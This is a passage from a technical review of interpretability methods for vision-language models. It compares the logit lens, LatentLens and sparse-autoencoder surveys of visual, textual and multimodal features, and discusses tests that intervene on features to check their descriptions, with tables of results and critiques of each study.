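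- Global words name something elsewhere in the image.

A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fell into any of these groups. This rule is generous, since four of the words can be nonsense and the fifth can describe another part of the picture. Accepting global words is partly justified because the image encoder mixes information between patches, but these words don't show that the vector describes its own patch. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the fitting interpretations from LatentLens were concrete.

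To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves, spread over the three methods. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the human labels in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which must have been about 51% to give this result. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The paper's own authors labeled the cases, with an average of 1.8 people per case, so their labels are not an independent check on GPT-5.

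### Results by layer and model

GPT-5 judged an average of 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens, across all 15 models and the layers tested. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole 44-point gap between LatentLens and the logit lens. If GPT-5 was wrong equally often for each method, and every error favoured LatentLens, its errors would account for about 31 percentage points.

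The results behind these averages differ widely between layers. In the nine models with newly trained connectors, the logit lens gave fitting words for less than 25% of visual tokens in the lower layers. In the three OLMo models, that share rose to 60–80% by layers 24 and 30, about as high as with LatentLens. In three other models, including LLaMA3 with SigLIP, it stayed low at every layer. LatentLens gave fitting words for 60–85% of visual tokens at nearly every layer of nearly every model, although the share fell to about 53% at the last layer in some OLMo models.

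How well EmbeddingLens worked depended mostly on the language model. It found fitting words for 34–62% of visual tokens in the OLMo models, 20–50% in the LLaMA3 models and fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 models.

The existing models varied more. LatentLens found at least one fitting word for an average of 86% of visual tokens in Molmo-7B-D and 78% in Molmo-72B, but only 55–62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it averaged 33–35%, which was still better than the two simpler methods. The vectors of the remaining tokens in those two models may contain things that words don't describe well, or LatentLens may be the wrong decoder for them.

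### Why the logit lens misses so much

Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the language model were usually most similar to word vectors from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16, rather than to input embeddings, even though the connector puts them in the same place as input embeddings. By that depth, a word's vector already contains information from its sentence. Similarly, the image encoder has already added information from the rest of the image to each patch's vector before it reaches the language model.

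The visual tokens then change little in the models with a frozen language model. Their cosine similarity to their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while that of text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. So for much of the network, visual tokens resemble words halfway through processing, and neither the input embeddings nor the unembedding matrix is designed to match vectors like these. In Qwen2-VL, whose language model was also trained on images, the similarity for visual tokens fell much further, from 0.96 to 0.10.

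Vector length may partly explain the logit-lens results. The vectors for visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as those for text tokens, and they were especially long in the LLaMA3 and Qwen2 models. A layer's update barely changes the direction of a very long vector, so visual tokens may reach the last layer without turning towards the output words. This would fit the better logit-lens results for OLMo, whose visual-token vectors were much shorter, but the paper does not test this explanation.

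Krojer and colleagues trained a tuned lens on about 1.15 million visual tokens for each of four models, but it didn't help. The table shows the average percentage of visual tokens judged interpretable.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
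| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

This is less surprising given that developers leave visual tokens out of the training loss. Nothing forces the final output at an image position to be meaningful, so a lens trained to predict that output may learn only noise or generic words.

The logit lens may give the next word instead of the current content at image positions too. Krojer and colleagues gave one model an image containing written words. At one patch, LatentLens gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato", apparently because the model had continued the phrase "couch potato".

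### How much the captions contribute

LatentLens takes its words from descriptions of photographs, so most of them name things one might see in a photograph. This gives it an advantage unrelated to finding the right vectors. The logit lens uses the full vocabulary, which also contains punctuation, fragments and pieces of computer code. For randomly sampled patches, it returned "UnitOfWork" and "CascadeType", which could hardly fit any picture.

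Suppose five caption words are unrelated to the patch, but each has a 10% chance of fitting something in the photograph. At least one will fit in $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$ of cases. If the words are instead tokens from the full vocabulary, each with a 1% chance of fitting, the figure is only 5%. These chances are invented, but they show how a difference in the words available to each decoder could look like a difference between the decoders themselves.

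LatentLens also gives the judge complete words. If the best match is one piece of "belfry", it can recover the rest of the word from the caption, whereas the logit lens has only the piece.

Several experiments by Krojer and colleagues bear on this problem. In the most direct one, GPT-5 judged only 11.7% of visual tokens interpretable when the connector had been trained for 100 steps, compared with 71.3% at the end of the same run. Access to caption words is therefore not enough to produce a high score.

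In another experiment, the researchers trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. The share of interpretable visual tokens fell from 72% to 38%, and none of the top five words matched those for the original model. The words that still passed were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of them may accurately describe what this model had learned about position. But "background" fits many photographs, and the judge's rule can evidently give a fairly high score to words that convey little about a particular patch.

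The corpus-size experiment is reassuring about cost, but less so about the choice of captions. Krojer and colleagues drew random samples from the stored vectors and tested three models at four layers:

| Share of the stored vectors | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

Using one hundredth of the collection gives almost the same score and cuts storage from 26 gigabytes to about 250 megabytes. All the samples come from Visual Genome, so they share its subject matter. The researchers acknowledge that the captions may influence the judgments and that LatentLens may work less well on some images, such as specialised scientific ones. They also suspect that the high share of nouns among the words, 45–50%, partly reflects how people caption photographs.

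Two comparisons would help separate the effect of the decoder from the effect of the words available to it. One would pair each patch's LatentLens words with a different photograph and measure how often the judge still accepts them. The other would restrict the logit lens to words that occur in the captions.

Even without these comparisons, the OLMo results are good evidence that the decoder matters. The logit lens succeeds on 60–80% of visual tokens near the final layer but on less than 25% in the lower layers. It uses the same vocabulary at every layer, so that vocabulary contains enough suitable words. LatentLens finds fitting words in the lower layers, so a failed logit-lens reading there is poor evidence that the vector is meaningless. It is uncertain how much of the 44-point gap comes from better decoding and how much from the captions.

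The exact words are also less reliable than the overall percentage. When the researchers retrained the connector with a different random seed, the share of interpretable visual tokens changed by only 0.4 percentage points. On average, half of the top five words changed, though the new words were closely related to the old ones. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix had a similar effect, so the agreement between images and words doesn't depend on a complicated connector.

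The caption around a word can add useful detail. In 50 cases that GPT-5 had accepted, the researchers found that the preceding context improved the description in 64%, made no difference in 28% and was misleading in 8%. A caption may contain details absent from the patch, so a match with "stone tower with gold clocks" is not evidence that the vector represents gold.

### Punctuation, articles and a shared component

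In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept the logit lens but changed the vector it was applied to. They found that the top tokens for image patches in layers 26 to 28 of the language model were often punctuation or words such as "a", "in" and "by". They attributed this to a component that visual tokens share with text in general.

To find the shared component, they collected captions from the model's training data and ran principal component analysis on the token vectors. The top components were nearly the same for several text datasets, while the lower ones differed more. They then removed the top $k$ components from each visual token:

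$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((h-m)\cdot c_i\big)\,c_i$$

where $m$ is the average text vector and $c_i$ is the $i$-th component.

Removing the shared part of a vector can help because the logit lens is linear apart from normalisation, so the scores from each part add up. For example, suppose the shared part adds 6 to the score of "a" and 1 to the score of "bench", while the part specific to the patch adds 0 to "a" and 4 to "bench". The totals are 6 for "a" and 5 for "bench", so "a" ranks first. Without the shared part, "bench" ranks first, with 4 against 0 for "a".

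In Saini and colleagues' examples, removing the components changed a comma-like token to "bench", "a" to "doorway", "in" to "man" and "by" to "refrigerator". These changes are striking, but they come from only 11 patches in four images. Without a count over randomly chosen patches, we can't tell how often the method recovers a good word, or how often it replaces a good word with a bad one.

Saini and colleagues argue that training forces visual tokens too close to text and that learned language patterns then hide visual detail. A simpler explanation for the decoded words is that the model gets no training signal at image positions. Its late layers prepare a next word at every position, and they may fall back on common words where no particular word should follow. Both explanations predict that commas and articles will appear among the decoded words.

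Other results suggest that the shared component does affect the model's answers. After Saini and colleagues removed it, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA's captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present (75.1%, down from 77.9%), so some of its improvement may come from naming fewer things. Qwen's captions did not show this drop.

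They also trained simple classifiers to recognise 80 kinds of object from the visual tokens, and these did better after the removal. Deleting part of a vector can't add information to it, so the removal must have made the existing information easier for the classifiers to extract.

The problem may be smaller for learned directions, because dictionary learning can put the shared component into its own direction or into the constant term of a sparse autoencoder's decoder. The other directions may then decode clearly. If "a" and "the" still appear at the top of many lists, removing the shared component is worth trying. Researchers should then publish both the original and corrected lists, since a direction that produces sensible words only after correction is weaker evidence than one that produces them without it.

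### Training patches to decode correctly

Another way to get better words is to train the model to produce them. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, found that logit-lens maps often worked poorly in Qwen2.5-VL. Such a map shows the probability of a chosen word, such as "cat", at every patch. They added a training objective called Logit Lens Loss:

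$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} -\log p(w \mid h_s) \;+\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus B|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus B} -\log\big(1 - p(w \mid h_s)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of all patches, $B$ contains those that overlap a box drawn around the object, $w$ is the word for the object, such as "cat", and $h_s$ is the last-layer vector at patch $s$. The first term raises the probability of $w$ inside the box and the second lowers it elsewhere. They added this loss, with a weight of 0.5, to the usual loss for predicting text.

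The table compares the original models with versions fine-tuned on the same data, with and without the added loss. The first measure is the overlap between the region found from the logit-lens map and the true region, as a percentage of the area covered by either. The second is accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, after training on such questions. The third is the score on VQAv2, a general test of answering questions about images.

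| Model | Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Region overlap (RefCOCOg) | 49.5 | 51.1 | 60.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object present or absent | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAv2 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Region overlap (RefCOCOg) | 53.2 | 54.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Object present or absent | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
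| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VQAv2 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

The loss clearly improves the maps, which it trains the model to do. It also helped on a task outside that training. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki asked LLaVA for the coordinates of an object's centre, in new images and with new kinds of object, the median error was 9.21 pixels with the loss, compared with 12.95 with ordinary fine-tuning. General question answering hardly changed.

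The training changed the vectors to suit the logit lens, so the lens is no longer an independent way to find out what they mean. Clear maps in the trained model therefore don't show that the original model represented cats in the same places. The boxes also introduce errors, because a box around a cat usually includes some sofa or grass, and the loss trains those patches to decode to "cat" as well. The method is less useful than a better decoder for interpreting an existing model, but it may be worth these drawbacks for building a model that people can inspect more easily.

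### Decodable content that the answer doesn't use

Even a correct reading of a patch shows only that the information is there. According to *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to interpretability methods for non-experts, the logit lens shows neither what the model will eventually say nor what it uses internally. For example, Krojer and colleagues found that models with the DINOv2 encoder wrote much worse captions than the others, with average scores of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10 instead of 6.6 to 7.1, even though their visual tokens were about as interpretable.

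In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a model answers wrongly despite having the right information. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs with human labels. The visual tokens come before the question, so their content depends only on the image.

VELens applies the logit lens but doesn't require the right word to come first. For a yellow object, VELens calculates the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow". It averages this share over the patches in the object's box, does the same at every layer, and gives the results to a small classifier that decides whether the model has encoded the colour. Suppose "a" ranks first, "yellow" 400th and every other colour below 2,000th. A list of the top-ranked words would look useless, but VELens would give "yellow"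 the maximum score.

This works much better than using the word's probability alone. For colour in LLaVA, the area under the ROC curve was 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the word's highest probability at any layer. The area is the chance that a correct attribute scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. Shape was harder, at 0.91, perhaps because a single patch rarely shows an object's outline.

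The researchers then looked only at wrong answers. They counted an error as a failure to use information the model had encoded if VELens found the right attribute and a second probe, based on attention, found the object. Both conditions held for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Because the probes can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each image and measured how often the probes then failed to find the evidence. If $q$ is the share of errors without detected evidence in the original images, and $q_-$ the share in the noisy ones, the bound is

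$$1 - \frac{q}{q_-}$$

For LLaVA, $q$ is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies that $q_-$ was about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

The bound assumes that the probes detect missing evidence at least as often when the model really lacks it as when the researchers add noise. This may not hold. Suppose the model has encoded the fire engine in a photograph but not its colour. "Red" may still outrank the other colours because fire engines are usually red, and VELens would then count the colour as encoded. Heavy noise also makes the fire engine harder to recognise, which removes this misleading clue. The probes would then detect missing evidence more often in the noisy images than in those where the model really lacks it, and the lower bound would be too high.

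An intervention provides some independent support. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the attention weights from the question to the object's patches by about 7.4, before rescaling, at every layer. As expected, this corrected more of the errors where the probes had detected the evidence (25.2%) than of those where they hadn't (12%). But about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so information that a classifier can read from the visual tokens may still be in a form that the rest of the model can't easily use.

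## Surveys of which directions respond to images, text or both

In a survey, researchers record the activations of thousands of directions on images and on text, then sort the directions into visual, textual and multimodal. The multimodal share ranges from under 4% to 77% across studies, and much of this variation comes from differences in the sorting rules.

### Neurons in CLIP's image encoder

The best-known early examples of multimodal neurons come from CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, describes neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one subject in very different forms. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". Another responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name.

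These neurons are multimodal only in a limited sense, because the image encoder receives the written name as pixels. CLIP's text encoder is a separate network, so neurons in the image encoder never receive text tokens.

CLIP has no unembedding matrix either, since it doesn't write text. To find words for a direction $u$ in the space that the two encoders share, a researcher has to choose candidate words or captions, run each one through the text encoder $E_T$, and rank them by

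$$\cos(E_T(t),\,u)$$

The result can contain only words from the candidate list. This method also measures how similar a caption's vector is to $u$, whereas vocabulary projection estimates which words $u$ makes a model more likely to write. For a neuron deeper in the image encoder, the researcher must first work out what that neuron contributes to the encoder's final output.

In a vision-language model such as LLaVA, visual and text tokens pass through the same language model, so a single direction can be active on both.

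### Counting responses neuron by neuron

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions through LLaVA-1.5-7B and recorded the activations of all 352,256 feed-forward neurons. For each neuron, they rescaled the activations to a range of 0 to 10 and kept the 50 samples that activated it most.

They counted a sample's image as activating the neuron if at least five visual tokens had an activation above 2, and its text if at least three text tokens had an activation above 3. They then labeled each sample visual, textual, multimodal (if both image and text passed) or unknown (if neither did). They call the share of the 50 samples with each label the probability that the neuron is of that type.

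With a cut-off of 80%, 5.4% of LLaVA's neurons were visual, 14.2% textual, 5.5% multimodal and 5.7% unknown. Of the 458,752 corresponding neurons in InternVL 2.5-8B, 8.6% were visual, 5.6% textual, 3.5% multimodal and 12.8% unknown. About 69% of the neurons in each model didn't reach 80% for any type, so they don't fit clearly into this scheme.

"Unknown" neurons still contribute to LLaVA's accuracy. When Xu and colleagues removed the 14.6% of the model's neurons that were at least 60% unknown, its accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead lowered it to 54.3%.

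A neuron counts as multimodal if the image and the text both activate it, even if they do so for different reasons. In the examples the researchers inspected, the images and text usually matched. For example, a neuron active on pictures of doughnuts was also active on the word. They also found a multimodal neuron that responded to both doughnuts and carrots, but they didn't count how often such mixtures occur.

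Automatic descriptions of the neurons predicted their activations only weakly. GPT-4o described each neuron from five of the neuron's top 20 samples, and the researchers used the description to predict activations on five others of the 20. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for textual ones and 0.235 for multimodal ones. The multimodal figure averages the correlations on images and text, so a good result on text can hide a poor one on images. The visual predictions were also crude, because a segmentation model marked each patch as active or inactive.

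Visual and textual neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in the late layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model first processes images and text separately and later combines them. But they always showed the text with its image, so a neuron may be active at the word "dog" because of the picture. More information from the image may have reached the text positions by the late layers, which could explain some of the increase in multimodal neurons.

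### One dictionary for patches and words

A sparse autoencoder for a vision-language model usually learns from vectors at both visual and text positions. Its features therefore form a shared dictionary, and the training objective does not assign any feature to one modality. Many of these autoencoders use a TopK rule, which keeps the $K$ largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero.

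Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, studied an existing autoencoder ($K=256$) for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They examined the first 5,000 of its 131,072 features, using images with questions and answers. For each feature, they averaged the activations over an image's 576 patches and, separately, over the text tokens. They then took the five samples with the highest image average and the five with the highest text average, and asked a larger model, LLaVA-72B, to describe what each set had in common.

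A feature could receive a visual description, a textual one, both or neither. The researchers called it multimodal if its two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 using the text encoders of both CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model. If the two descriptions were less similar, the researchers assigned the feature to the modality whose description better fitted the samples from that modality. This gave 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features.

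The last number depends strongly on the threshold. Of 249 features, apparently all those with two descriptions, 223 pass at a threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9.

Lanza and colleagues also report that their visual descriptions are up to 45% better than those from an earlier method, presented in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen, Li and Liu, 2025). They compared each feature's images with every description and checked whether the feature's own description was among the $n$ best matches. Averaged over $n$ from 1 to 5, the success rate measured with ALIGN rose from 22% with the earlier method to 67% with theirs, an increase of 45 percentage points.

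However, the new method described only 602 features from images, including the multimodal ones, while the earlier method described 1,391. If the success rates cover all these features, the number of successes rose by roughly a third, from about 306 to 403. Much of the improvement in the rate would then come from leaving difficult features undescribed. On a second test, which compared the images with broad categories such as "object" or "texture", the two methods had nearly the same average scores.

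Unlike the earlier method, the new one shows LLaVA-72B the question and answer along with the masked image, and it also supplies the images for textual descriptions. This context may help the model recognise a small patch, but it can also make the two descriptions agree for the wrong reason. In the texts for a multimodal feature labelled "breakfast food", the active tokens include "eggs" and "bacon" but also "and", "like" and "using". Only the context connects "using" with breakfast, and LLaVA-72B receives that context in both the text and the picture.

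### Features with two unrelated descriptions

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) report separately how many features have two descriptions and how many of those pairs agree. They trained autoencoders with 114,688 features on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using images with one-sentence captions written by another model.

For each feature, Liao and colleagues collected ten images and ten captions. One model described the active part of each image. Another described the active words in each caption, summarised each set of ten descriptions, and scored the agreement between the two summaries from 0 to 1. It was instructed to score "dog species" and "dog" as 1, "dog" and "dog tongue" as 0.7, two different breeds as 0.5, and unrelated concepts as 0. Liao and colleagues count any score above 0 as consistent.

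At layer 5, 77.2% of the describable features of an ordinary autoencoder had both a visual and a textual description, but only 29.4% of those pairs were consistent, even by this generous standard. More than half of all describable features therefore had unrelated visual and textual descriptions.

The researchers tried to improve this with a structured autoencoder. It divides each image into 20 regions, grouping patches that are close together and attend to one another. Let $s_j^g$ be the square root of the sum of squared activations of feature $j$ over the patches in region $g$. Besides the usual reconstruction loss, training penalises

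$$L_{es}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}s_j^g\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{gs}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j^g$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $G$ the number of regions. For these penalties, an activation counts as either 0 or 1. If a feature is active on four patches in the same region, $s$ is 2 there and the feature adds 4 to the sum in $L_{es}$. If the four patches are in four different regions, it adds $(1+1+1+1)^2 = 16$. The first penalty thus encourages a feature to stay within one region, and the second encourages each region to use few features.

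Each value in the table's last two columns is the share of features with two descriptions multiplied by the share of those description pairs that agree. All figures are percentages.

| Layer | Two descriptions, ordinary | Two descriptions, structured | Pairs that agree, ordinary | Pairs that agree, structured | Agreeing features among all described, ordinary | Agreeing features among all described, structured |
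|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 22.7 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 48.2 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 25.2 | 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 | 40.4 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 30.8 | 31.9 | 20.2 | 17.5 |

At every layer, the structured autoencoder's pairs of descriptions agree more often. But fewer of its features have two descriptions, so a smaller share of its features overall have descriptions that agree, except at layer 5. The structured autoencoder may remove some accidental responses to a second modality, along with some real ones.

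The structured features also match image regions better, with the average overlap at layer 15 rising from 0.516 to 0.594. The test regions come from the same grouping procedure as the training regions, so the result mainly confirms that the penalties work as intended.

### Why the proportions differ so much

The table compares the surveys. The first two rows give percentages of all neurons, using the 80% cut-off, and the last two give percentages of the features that received a description.

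| Model and units | Visual | Textual | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, neurons | 5.4 | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| InternVL 2.5-8B, neurons | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, layer 24 features | 16.2 | 79.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 5 features (ordinary autoencoder) | 17.8 | 5.0 | 77.2 |

The gap between 4.6% and 77.2% comes partly from different definitions. Lanza and colleagues require the two descriptions to match, while Liao and colleagues only require both to exist. If we count the 249 features from LLaVA-NeXT that apparently have two descriptions, the lower figure rises to 8.6%, still far below 77.2%.

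Another likely reason is how readily the describing models find something in common. Liao and colleagues obtained a description for 98.8% of features at layer 5, compared with 58% for LLaVA-NeXT. Their figure fell to 66.4% when they asked one model to summarise the images or texts directly, without describing each one first. Their two-stage method may be better at recognising partial objects, but it is also lenient. One example in its instructions gives "human eye with expressive features" as the correct summary of ten descriptions, only four of which mention eyes or faces.

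The models, layers and datasets differ too, so these surveys can't tell us whether Qwen2.5-VL really has more multimodal features than LLaVA-NeXT.

### Describable in both, responsive to one

Suppose a direction is active on image patches that show a dog and, through later layers, makes the model more likely to output "dog". Vocabulary projection gives "dog", and the top-activating images show dogs. But the direction may never be active when the word "dog" appears in the input text. Vocabulary projection computes $W_U u$, which doesn't involve any input text. A neuron that turns image content into words would fit this pattern.

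With captioned images, a feature that responds to text can appear to respond to pictures. Lanza and colleagues classed a feature labelled "black and white photography" as textual because it is active on phrases such as "black and white". The texts that activate it accompany black-and-white photographs, so someone who ranked whole samples by activation and looked only at the pictures would see a consistent set of such photographs.

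A direction can also respond to both modalities without representing the same concept in each. One feature from the structured autoencoder is active on images of pugs and on the word "umpire". Another responds to city skylines in images and to descriptions of Pomeranians in text. By contrast, a third is active on images of dogs in many settings and on the words "dog" and "puppy", as expected of a multimodal dog feature.

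To tell these cases apart, a researcher could present images without captions and sentences without images, then calculate

$$\Delta_{image}=\bar v(\text{dog images})-\bar v(\text{other images}), \qquad \Delta_{text}=\bar v(\text{dog texts})-\bar v(\text{other texts})$$

where $\bar v$ is the average activation. A direction that represents dogs in both modalities should have clearly positive values for both. The other images and texts should include cats and wolves, or a direction for animals in general would pass as well. With the model's usual text left out, any difference in $\Delta_{image}$ must come from the images, and $\Delta_{text}$ can't depend on a picture.

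The activations for the "dog" concepts in DePALM come from just before the model writes "dog", so the concepts' words and photographs don't show whether reading "dog" would activate the same directions.

### How the data change the labels

The proportion of images and texts in a dataset can change whether a direction is classified as textual or visual. Suppose a direction has an activation of 10 on texts about dogs and 6 on images of dogs. If a dataset of separate images and texts has at least 50 dog texts, they fill all of the top 50 places and the direction appears purely textual. If it has only ten dog texts and at least 40 dog images, images fill 40 of the 50 places, and the direction is classified as visual under an 80% cut-off. Ranking images and texts separately avoids this problem.

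Caption length also affects whether a direction counts as responding to text, because Xu and colleagues require at least three strongly activated text tokens. A detailed description may mention a dog several times, but a one-sentence caption may contain "dog" only once and fail the test. How a model splits words into tokens can also change the result. LLaVA splits "doughnuts" into four tokens, so a single mention could be enough.

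Lanza and colleagues tested the effect of the dataset by re-examining the first 1,000 features with questions about COCO images, using the same model and autoencoder.

| Dataset | Textual | Visual | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT data | 639 | 85 | 19 |
| COCO subset | 537 | 57 | 9 |

The number of multimodal features fell from 19 to nine on COCO. We can't tell whether those nine were among the original 19, because the table in the paper that should give similarities between the two sets of concepts repeats the feature counts. Even on the original data, the first 1,000 features aren't typical. Of these, 639 are textual, compared with an average of 413 per 1,000 among the other 4,000. The order of an autoencoder's features should be arbitrary, so this difference is a reason to be cautious about extending the proportions to the remaining 126,072 features.

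### Dictionaries tested only on images

*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns visual concepts at two levels, using only images. Its first autoencoder learns 20,000 directions from a model's activations. The second learns 10,000 features from the first's decoder vectors, so directions with similar vectors can share a broader concept, as those for trucks and jeeps share "vehicle". The two autoencoders train together, so the second can influence which directions the first learns.

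The researchers measured each group's coherence by averaging the image embeddings for each direction, giving more weight to images that activated it strongly, and then calculating the average cosine between the directions in the group. For Qwen3-VL-4B on COCO, the mean score was 0.980, compared with 0.461 for the next-best method. When the same clustering procedure was applied to every method's dictionary, the scores were 0.933 and 0.706, so the advantage doesn't depend only on how the groups are formed.

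The median score on COCO rounded to 1.000, which is surprisingly high for groups that should contain different concepts. Trucks and jeeps should produce similar average embeddings, but not nearly identical ones. Many groups may contain near-duplicates, or directions active on so many images that their averages all approach the dataset average.

None of these scores measures whether the "vehicle" group responds to the word "vehicle". For Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3-4B, the directions are in the visual encoder, which has no text tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, Zhao and colleagues used layer 39 of the language model, so the same dictionary could be tested on sentences without images.

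## Intervening on a direction to test its description

To find out whether a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the direction while the model runs and compare the result with the model's normal output. The direction's activations show when it is present, and its word list shows which tokens it points towards, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

### Removing and adding a direction

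Ablation removes a direction. If a dictionary gives $u$ an activation of $v$ in the hidden vector $h$, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h - vu$ and runs the remaining layers as usual. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha u$. Clamping is a form of steering that holds the activation at a chosen value $m$ by adding $(m - v)u$.

Suppose two directions are active on exactly the same photographs of dogs, but the model uses only one of them to write "dog". Their top-activating images are identical, so any description based on the images fits both. Vocabulary projection might not distinguish them either, because later layers can cancel a direction's direct contribution. But ablating the direction the model uses makes "dog" less likely, while ablating the other changes nothing.

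Ablation tests whether the model needs a direction on inputs where that direction is normally present. It can miss a direction the model uses if another direction carries the same information. Steering tests what a direction can do, even on inputs where it is normally absent, so an effect under steering doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction.

### Three sources for a description

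*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) used steering to compare descriptions based on a feature's inputs with descriptions based on its outputs. It studied sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. All of these models are text-only.

GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions from one of three kinds of data:

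- Top-activating examples, usually the five texts with the highest activations.
- The 50 tokens at each end of the ranking from vocabulary projection.
- Measured token changes. The researchers ran 32 random passages through the model with the feature clamped to a high value, averaged the change in each token's logit, and kept the 20 tokens at each end.

The changes measured when intervening on a direction include effects that pass through later layers, which vocabulary projection leaves out. In the worked example with the four-token vocabulary, these changes would give the total scores, not just the direct contributions.

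The researchers also combined the sources, either by giving GPT-4o mini all the raw data at once or by joining the finished descriptions end to end.

### A test for inputs and a test for outputs

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A sentence's activation was the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The description passed if the first five sentences had a higher average activation than the other five.

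In the output test, the model continued three short openings, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at four strengths, two positive and two negative. This gave 12 texts of up to 25 tokens. The researchers did the same for two randomly chosen features, and GPT-4o mini had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

To make the strengths comparable, they chose each one so that the model's next-token probabilities moved by a fixed amount. They measured this with the KL divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

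$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

and set it to 0.25 or 0.5. For scale, changing the odds between two tokens from 50:50 to 80:20 gives a divergence of about 0.2.

The first table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, and the second shows the percentage that passed the output test. The 95% confidence intervals extend 1.3 to 2.8 points either way. "MLP" stands for the feed-forward layers.

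| Input test | Gemma-2 residual-stream features | Gemma-2 MLP features | Llama-3.1 residual-stream features | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6 | 50.4 | 30.3 | 85.6 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 71.2 |
| Token changes | 44.7 | 22.3 | 21.4 | 74.0 |
| Projection and token changes, raw data | 53.1 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 72.4 |
| All three, raw data | 66.6 | 55.7 | 36.0 | 86.2 |
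| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 | 31.6 | 28.5 | 84.9 |

| Output test | Gemma-2 residual-stream features | Gemma-2 MLP features | Llama-3.1 residual-stream features | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 49.2 | 35.1 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 56.5 | 37.2 | 64.2 | 45.8 |
| Token changes | 54.9 | 40.3 | 72.0 | 43.8 |
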